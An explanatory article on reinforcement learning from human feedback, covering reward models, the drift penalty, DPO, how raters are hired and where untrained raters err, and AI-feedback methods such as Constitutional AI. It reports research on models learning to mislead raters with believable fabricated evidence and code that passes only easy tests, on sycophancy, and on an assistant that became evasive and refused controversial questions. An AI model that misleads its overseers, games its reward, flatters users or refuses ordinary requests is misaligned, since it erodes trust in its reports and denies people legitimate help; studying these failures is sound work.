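# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the declining role of unskilled raters

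## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what do raters do in it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its output. Chatbot developers use it to turn a language model, which by itself only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. The judgments come from raters, who are paid by a developer or its contractors to compare, score or correct the model's answers, or to write example answers themselves. Most of the method relies on preference comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt.

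Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that such comparisons could train large neural networks, and OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model in 2022. Models have since taken over many of the comparisons that raters used to make, but people are still involved. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked OpenAI documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the company's models, and that some of those prompts contained sensitive personal information.

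### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but predicting text is a different aim from helping the person who typed the prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, illustrates the difference with a French prompt that asks for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3, the pretrained model, responded with three more writing assignments, a plausible continuation of a page of writing exercises.

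Supervised fine-tuning closes part of the gap. Raters write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 for InstructGPT, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives two reasons why buying more examples isn't enough. Good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to imitate. Picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

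The fine-tuned model writes two or more answers to each prompt, and a rater picks the one they prefer. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, since political positions change. The user preferred the second answer.

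### The reward model

The last stage of training needs far more judgments than a developer would want to buy from people. For InstructGPT, this stage involved 256,000 answers. The developer therefore uses the raters' comparisons to train a reward model, which supplies the judgments from then on. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score r, for a given prompt and answer.

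The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.73, so the formula predicts that a rater will pick A about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

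To fit the scores, the developer minimises −log P(the choice the rater made), averaged over all comparisons. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. The unexpected choice, B, also changes the scores more, in the ratio 0.73 to 0.27. This helps correct the reward model when it is wrong, but it also means that a rater's mistake on an easy pair changes the scores more than a correct choice would have.

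### Training the policy, and the penalty for drift

The policy is the model under training, the one that produces the answers. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. For each prompt the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far any one update can move the model. No rater reads these answers. The objective has two parts:

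maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The penalty for a single answer is β times the logarithm of (probability under the policy / probability under the starting model). InstructGPT used β = 0.02, so if its policy became a thousand times as likely as the starting model to write some answer, that answer would lose about 0.14 points of reward.

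The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model because the reward model learned from judgments of the kind of text the starting model writes, and it is reliable only on similar text. Without the penalty, the optimiser will find text that scores well for bad reasons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this reason and add that the policy can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

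*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI and DeepMind, describes an early case of the underlying problem. In one test, the researchers trained the reward model for the video game Pong only on comparisons from the start of training. A program supplied these comparisons using the game's true score. Some of the resulting players learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally forever. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped, and chatbot developers can likewise ask raters to compare answers from the newer policy.

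A drift penalty does not correct a reward model's errors about ordinary answers. If raters consistently prefer the worse of two such answers, the policy can move towards the worse one without drifting far. The training also lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public language benchmarks. Increasing the penalty's weight, β, reduced the reward considerably without fully restoring those scores. Mixing some pretraining text into the updates worked better.

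Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a variant without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution to the objective above, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. Solving for the reward gives β · log(policy / starting model) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so Bradley-Terry becomes a formula in the policy's own probabilities, and the developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The drift penalty is still implicit in the formula, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) traces it to the starting model's presence there. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. DPO reduces computation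 and engineering work but needs the same comparisons from raters.

### Contractors and video clips, 2017

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted a way to train systems on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it or write it as a formula. They also required that "non-expert users" be able to do the teaching.

The raters in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" were contractors who did not know the environments or the algorithm. Each contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, spending three to five seconds on each comparison. The robot tasks took 700 comparisons each and the Atari games 5,500, or between half an hour and five hours of human time. For the robot called Hopper, contractors were told to prefer the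 clip in which its centre moved further right, and to break ties by height. For the Atari games, they first had to play the game for five minutes. About 5,000 labels cost an estimated $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

The paper reports no screening test for raters and no rate of agreement between them. The closest it comes to allowing for error is assuming, in the reward model's formula, that raters answer at random 10% of the time. However, the researchers also trained on comparisons generated from each task's true reward, which provides an indirect check on the quality of the human ones. On the robot tasks, human comparisons mostly ranged from half as efficient as the generated ones to equally efficient. In the game Qbert, the system trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. On the Ant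 robot task, human comparisons worked better than the true reward, apparently because the raters' instructions told them to favour a robot that was standing upright.

Because time was short, the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks themselves instead of using contractors. They also spent less than an hour making the 900 comparisons that taught a simulated robot to backflip.

### From clips to text

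Text was harder to judge. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters from the data-labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four passages. The researchers agreed with each other on only about 60% of these choices, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the raters on 38% of choices about sentiment and 46% of choices about summaries. Low agreement is hard to act on because the raters could be careless or the question could lack a clear answer.

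*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports how often people preferred the same summary from a pair, where guessing would give 50% agreement. On one set of summaries, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A good deal of the disagreement therefore came from the comparisons themselves rather than from the raters. Across the training data, raters agreed with one another 72% of the time. Several raters per pair would have given more reliable labels, but the project usually bought only one label per pair to cover more pairs.

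### InstructGPT's forty raters, 2022

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. They chose them on four criteria:

- agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive (toxic, sexual, violent, political and so on);
- agreement with the researchers on how to rank several answers;
- the quality of the candidate's own written responses to delicate prompts;
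- the candidate's own account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could spot sensitive speech.

The rough cut-offs were 75% for both kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the writing. Tact and agreement with OpenAI's researchers mattered a lot, but none of the criteria tested knowledge of a subject.

The raters ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the rankings produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons for training the reward model, before OpenAI dropped the ties. Usually only one rater ranked the answers to each prompt, to limit costs.

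The raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. This comparison wasn't designed to test screening, so it is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that screening made raters more consistent. In another experiment, reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of other raters 69.6% of the time, not far below the rate at which raters agreed with each other.

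Comparisons of this quality were enough to make a large difference. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, and they preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. The unscreened group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues specify that they aligned the model to the preferences of their raters, who worked for pay under instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written.

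### A rating task from the rater's side

A screenshot of the InstructGPT interface shows one rating task. The prompt asks for a summary of a news article. One candidate answer describes a team from Yale and the University of California, Davis, who studied the sounds parrots make. Another describes experiments in which parrots identified the number of food items, up to six. Both read well enough, so the rater has to check the article to see which one it supports.

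The rater scores each answer from 1 to 7 and answers a list of yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it fails to follow the instruction, gives harmful advice, or expresses a moral judgment. The rater then ranks all the answers from best to worst, and ties are welcome when answers are about equally good.

Raters use written guidelines to judge hard cases. In the guidelines for InstructGPT's final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness. A much more helpful answer can still rank higher if it is only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject is not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer says that she didn't, and "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading. Raters who are still unsure should pick the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

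OpenAI had set a different order for the training data, with helpfulness first, so a rater who followed the rules both times could give opposite verdicts on the same pair of answers. Guidelines also affect the model's behavior. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT wrote a paragraph about how many unpredictable factors there were. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this kind of hedging came partly from their instruction to raters to reward epistemic humility.

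The time a rater gets for each task varies, and developers seldom publish it. The InstructGPT screenshot shows a clock reading five minutes and 39 seconds. Documents that Bloomberg obtained in 2023 gave contract workers on Google's chatbot as little as three minutes to audit an answer, according to the extract in OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked*. It is unclear how much of the Google work is RLHF in the strict sense. Google said, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that raters' feedback helps to measure its systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models".

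There is little public evidence on all this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which proposes audits of raters' working conditions, found little direct evidence about preference ranking in particular. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) compares how developers choose raters, instruct them, check their work and combine their votes. These practices differ greatly between developers, and the technical reports often give no reasons for them.

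### Generalist raters, expert raters and the word "unskilled"

Companies hire generalist raters for tasks that need no special training, and expert raters for their knowledge of a field such as medicine, law or programming. Both can do the same thing on screen. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared pieces of legal work much as InstructGPT's raters compared summaries about parrots, but few people outside the profession could have judged the legal work well.

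Companies differ in how they distinguish generalist raters from more skilled ones. GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, has "generalist raters" and better-paid "super raters", according to workers in a Guardian report reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). An advertisement from Turing, a company that recruits raters, asks for "generalist raters" to hold short conversations with several chatbots and compare them, but one requirement is owning a business with more than ten employees.

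"Unskilled" describes a task that a careful reader can do after studying the guidelines, whatever other skills that reader has. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey, 17 had a university degree, including seven with a master's. One of Google's raters described colleagues to the Guardian as "people with expertise who are doing a lot of great writing work".

Whether a rating task requires training can vary from one prompt to the next. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. Until December 2024, Google's guidelines for raters at the contractor GlobalLogic had a similar rule, with coding and mathematics as examples. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google then reportedly told GlobalLogic to stop letting raters skip these items, so a prompt that required a mathematician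 could go to a rater who hadn't been hired for mathematics.

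## What do untrained raters get wrong?

A rater who knows no mathematics can still tell a worked solution from nonsense. Some comparisons from early chatbots were this easy, because one answer ignored the instruction or went off topic. When both answers are fluent and on topic, the difference may be a wrong step partway through a solution or a program that fails on an unusual input. Untrained raters can miss these errors, so their choices depend less on which answer is better.

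A developer can average out raters' random errors by buying more labels, but systematic errors recur in the same direction, so the reward model learns them.

Untrained raters go wrong in at least four ways: they cannot check the answers, they choose between them by surface features, they have no settled preference to report, or they hand the task to a chatbot. The usual remedies are clearer guidelines, more time, screening and better tools. Only some of these make raters more skilled, and a remedy for one problem can be useless for another.

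### Raters who cannot check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct and could write and run their own tests.

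These raters were more capable than "untrained" suggests. The 35 readers were native English speakers from Upwork, and most said they were teachers, writers, editors or students. The ten programmers were engineering and computer science students with Python experience. They earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

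| Task and source of the reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

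The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, raters ended up wrong more than half the time, so a vote among several of them would probably not have helped. Raters didn't put in less effort either. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540).

Training changed the kind of mistake the raters had to find. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence, which included statistics, was more believable. In programming, one of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests,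 but its plainer layout made the error easy to find.

Both models had only 7 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, and the programming result is partly due to a reward that consisted of easy tests. In a more informative control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead. Accuracy improved and the models misled raters far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

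Giving raters more time has a good chance of working on the reading task, since the benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. It makes the labels more expensive without making anyone more skilled, though, and it could still fail, because the reward model in the first row had also learned from judgments that people made without a time limit. In programming, ten more minutes help only a rater who can think of a harder test. The remedy there is a skilled rater, or a set of tests thorough enough to replace the rater's judgment. Critiques written by a model can help as well. Guidelines do very little here, because a rater can know that truthfulness comes first and still not know which answer is true.

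Contractors don't always give raters the training they need. In a survey by the Communications Workers of America, 87% of respondents said they regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training. A union has an interest in such a result, but the finding is consistent with reports that Google told GlobalLogic to stop letting raters skip items outside their expertise.

### Raters swayed by surface features

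Some answers please raters for reasons unrelated to their quality. The best-studied case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected from crowd workers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted this formula:

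P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the feature's weight, inferred from the raters' choices. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference in scores split into named parts. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

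Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature of an answer changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then asked crowd workers to choose between two answers to each of 266 common misconceptions, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed persuasively. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They had no internet access, and on the hard items they often could not tell which argument was right. The reward model used for Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgments, did no better. On the hardest misconceptions,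 it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

A newer paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that raters have no general taste for flattery. It separated agreement with true or reasonable claims from agreement with claims that needed correcting. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of the preference for agreeable answers came from cases where agreement was appropriate. A judge model did the grading, but it matched the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 test items.

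Raters' bias towards agreement depends heavily on who judges, what they judge and what instructions they have. When users made false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, a slight preference for disagreement. Even when raters choose sensibly, a reward model trained on many examples of users who are right may learn simply that agreement scores well.

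Raters are not the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which then increased some forms of sycophancy.

Length and confidence can mislead people too. Wen and colleagues cite 2023 research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or verbose. They also describe a 2023 model that was trained with a reward model based on Stack Exchange users' votes and learned to write longer, lower-quality answers.

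Guidelines are more likely to correct these errors than ones the rater can't see. A developer can tell raters to ignore length, or to check a claim before rewarding agreement with it. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment is compatible with this, although the two differ in much besides instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also propose rebalancing the data to include enough cases in which the user is wrong. Neither guidelines nor rebalancing requires skilled raters. Internet access would help with many misconceptions, but for the hardest ones the rater also needs the skill to judge which sources to trust and how to read them.

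### Raters with no settled preference

People who have no opinion on a question will usually answer it anyway. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF assumes the rater has a preference and the task captures it, and that both assumptions often fail. The paper draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers.

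A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so a different wording can produce a different choice. Raters can also mean different things by the same word. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may be consistent, so asking them the same question twice won't expose the misunderstanding.

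Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which a rater had scored nearly the same thing twice. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers interpreted the first case as a non-attitude and the second as a constructed preference, since a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

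PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 raters scored how harmful prompts were, including reworded versions of the same prompt. When two prompts meant the same thing, 70.8% of the scores were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The argument casts the most doubt on judgments about values and harm. Raters with below-median inconsistency scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This looks like systematic error, but it may also reflect how inconsistency is measured, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether dropping the most inconsistent raters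 would produce a better reward model.

Labels on greetings are worthless by the same argument, but a developer loses little by discarding them. Choices between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one are still useful, as the researchers accept. Weak preferences are also useful if they are stable, such as when a rater picks A over B three times out of four.

Both datasets contain scores for single items, so they make ordinary preference comparisons look less reliable than they are. A rater who is 30 points more generous on Tuesday than on Monday may still prefer the same answer on both days, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. The order and wording of the options can still change people's choices, but this evidence doesn't measure how often that happens in RLHF.

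Screening raters by background is a poor way to reduce inconsistency, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of it. The inconsistency also persisted among raters who passed attention checks. A developer could instead repeat a few items to see which raters or questions give unstable results. It could also let raters choose "no preference", much as InstructGPT's raters could record ties. Guidelines that define "helpful" should reduce misunderstandings, and raters who practise on examples until they all apply the definition the same way are learning a skill. But this training won't give someone a settled view on a question they have never considered.

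Working conditions might also shift preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that raters under prolonged stress come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. It reports no data from raters, and its numbers are illustrative. If 20% of labels come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference moves by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, however many raters the developer hires. A reward model would learn to score the comforting answer about 0.12 higher. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of that answer by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

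The proposed audit would check whether raters' choices change as they work longer and see more distressing material, but most of the necessary records belong to developers. The planned pilot examines only the answers of public models, so it could not show that stress affected raters' choices. If stress does affect them, the remedy is better working conditions, whatever the raters' skills.

### Raters who hand the task to a chatbot

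When a rater copies a chatbot's choice, the developer pays for human feedback but gets AI feedback, without knowing which model produced it or how the rater prompted that model.

The best-known estimate of how many crowd workers use language models is now old. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a summarisation task and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of them had used a language model. Summarising is close to an ideal task for a chatbot, and chatbot use also varies widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025 and found signs of chatbot use in over 80% of responses on Mechanical Turk but under 10% on Prolific.

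In the newest measurement, from October 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues observed AI use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to their 712,930 submissions (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*). All the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68% had used it on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions. That rate did not rise detectably in more than three years. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

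This is reassuring about Prolific, but it covers research studies rather than AI developers' rating work, and it misses other chatbots. AI assistance was also more likely on longer and better-paid tasks, so it may be more common in demanding rating work than in quick comparisons. It does happen in work for AI developers. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors who helped improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI, but this doesn't show how common the practice is.

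Rules against AI use do little on their own. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions with a payment decision in studies that explicitly banned AI, and the organisers approved and paid for all 60. Xu and Malkin detected no violations among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use chatbots, but such use was low to begin with. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered response quality.

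Detecting raters' use of models is also hard. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, a survey by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), 44 of 100 researchers with crowdsourcing experience had noticed model-written answers, mostly from the style or from suspiciously fast work. A preference comparison leaves no prose to inspect. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended answers, but about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other fixed formats.

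Because a few workers do most of it, tracking each person's record across many tasks is more promising. But this works only if the person who passed the screening also does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for Prolific, the AI-training platform Outlier and similar companies.

Attention checks keep raters attentive but don't make them more skilled, and they cost money. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 workers, mainly for inattention, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 labels and were more accurate, although the difference was not statistically significant.

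Developers can also use language models to label text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers labelled texts from earlier studies and agreed with the human coders less often than language models did.

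## How does a model compare two answers in a rater's place?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a judge model instead of a human rater to compare answers, and leaves the rest of the RLHF pipeline unchanged. In Liu and colleagues' statistical terms, the probability that a model prefers answer A replaces the probability that a person does. The effect on the policy depends on how closely the two probabilities match and on the direction of the model's errors.

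### From two readings to one label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure for Google's PaLM 2 models. The judge's prompt starts with instructions, which can be just a question about which answer is better or something close to the guidelines a human rater would get. A few solved examples may follow. The text and the two answers come next, followed by a last line such as "Preferred Response=", so that the natural next token is the label of one of the answers.

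The judge's instructions contain the written standard. A typical set, in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and tells the judge to ignore the answers' length and order.

The developer can read the probabilities the judge gives to "A" and "B" as the next token and rescale them to add up to 1, so the judge doesn't need to write out a verdict. If "A" gets 0.48 and "B" gets 0.12, with the rest spread over other tokens, A's share is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80.

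That number depends partly on which answer came first. When Lee and colleagues reversed the order, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. If answer A gets 0.80 when it comes first and 0.55 when it comes second, the label is (0.80 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.675. A judge that always gave 0.9 to the first answer would give A 0.9 and then 0.1, which average to 0.5, or no preference. Swapping does not correct a bias toward long answers, because the longer answer is the same one in both orders.

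The reward model then learns from the label through a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that gives each answer its share:

loss = −0.675 · log sigmoid(r_A − r_B) − 0.325 · log sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

This loss is lowest when the reward model also predicts 67.5% for A, which takes a score difference of log(0.675 / 0.325) ≈ 0.73. If the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, it predicts 73%, so the label of 0.675 pulls the scores slightly closer together, whereas a human rater's choice of A, which amounts to a label of 1, would push them further apart. The soft label therefore shows that the pair was close, provided that the judge's probabilities are well calibrated. The rest of training proceeds as in RLHF.

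The judge can also reason before it chooses. Lee and colleagues first asked the model for a written explanation, added it to the prompt, and then read off the probabilities. Even with the best prompts, the model's choices matched human choices less than two percentage points more often than with a prompt that had no examples or reasoning.

Some developers discard doubtful pairs instead of giving them soft labels. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), which trains a reward model for grammar correction, kept a pair only when three model judgments were unanimous. Where human annotators reached a consensus, it matched 77.4% of the kept labels and 57.9% of the discarded ones. The difference is in the expected direction, though the check started from only 100 pairs. A drawback of this filter is that it leaves few close comparisons for training the reward model.

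### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced RLAIF at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, partly because crowd workers had rewarded an earlier assistant for evasive replies to harmful requests. As a result, the assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The human labels were also opaque, since nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and see what objective they add up to. The researchers replaced the harmlessness labels with a "constitution", a short list of principles in plain English.

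The first phase produces training examples through critique and revision. It starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model is then prompted to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. The procedure repeats until there are four revisions, each using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

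The first revision usually removed most of the harm, but many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated. Large models did about as well when they revised without writing a critique first. Bai and colleagues kept the step anyway because the critiques might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate judge model compares them. The judge is given the conversation, both answers as options (A) and (B), and one principle, again drawn at random from 16. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The judge's probabilities for the two options become the label. Anthropic trained one reward model on these labels and human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

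| Ingredient | Source |
|---|---|
| 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness | Crowd workers |
| 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness | A judge model applying the principles |
| Prompts designed to draw out harmful answers | People (42,496) and a model (140,335) |
| Principles | Anthropic's researchers |
| About 18,400 comparisons to evaluate the results | Crowd workers |

AI labels made up 57% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. The principles replaced only the crowd workers' judgments of harm. The model that wrote the critiques had been trained to be helpful using human feedback.

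Soft labels, which are the judge's probabilities for each answer, worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. But a judge that has just argued for one answer gives it a probability close to 1, which makes the soft label almost the same as a label of 1. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that 98% became 60%. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

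Too much training against the reward model also made some policies scold users or add stock reassurance, such as telling them they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help. With human labels, the same correction would have required new guidelines and another round of paid comparisons. Because principles are so easy to rewrite, the few people who write them have a lot of influence. Bai and colleagues had chosen theirs ad hoc and wanted a larger group of people to revise them.

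Crowd workers judged the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. But the workers who provided those labels were simply asked about harm, while the workers who evaluated the new models were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Training on human labels collected under the new instructions might have narrowed the gap.

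### Scoring answers without a reward model

To avoid relying on a reward model that gets less reliable as the policy drifts, Lee and colleagues also let the judge score the policy's answers directly during reinforcement learning. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

s = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

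If the judge gives 20% to a score of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the answer gets 7.1. The researchers then rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1.

When direct scoring and the reward-model version used the same small PaLM 2 model as the judge, human evaluators preferred the summaries from direct scoring 60% of the time, or 56% after an adjustment for length. The drawback of direct scoring is that it takes more computation, because the judge has to read every answer the policy writes during training, whereas the reward-model version uses the judge only once, to label the pairs.

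A model can also score each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score is labeled as preferred. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that labels made this way agreed with human choices more often than labels from a judge that saw both answers and picked one.

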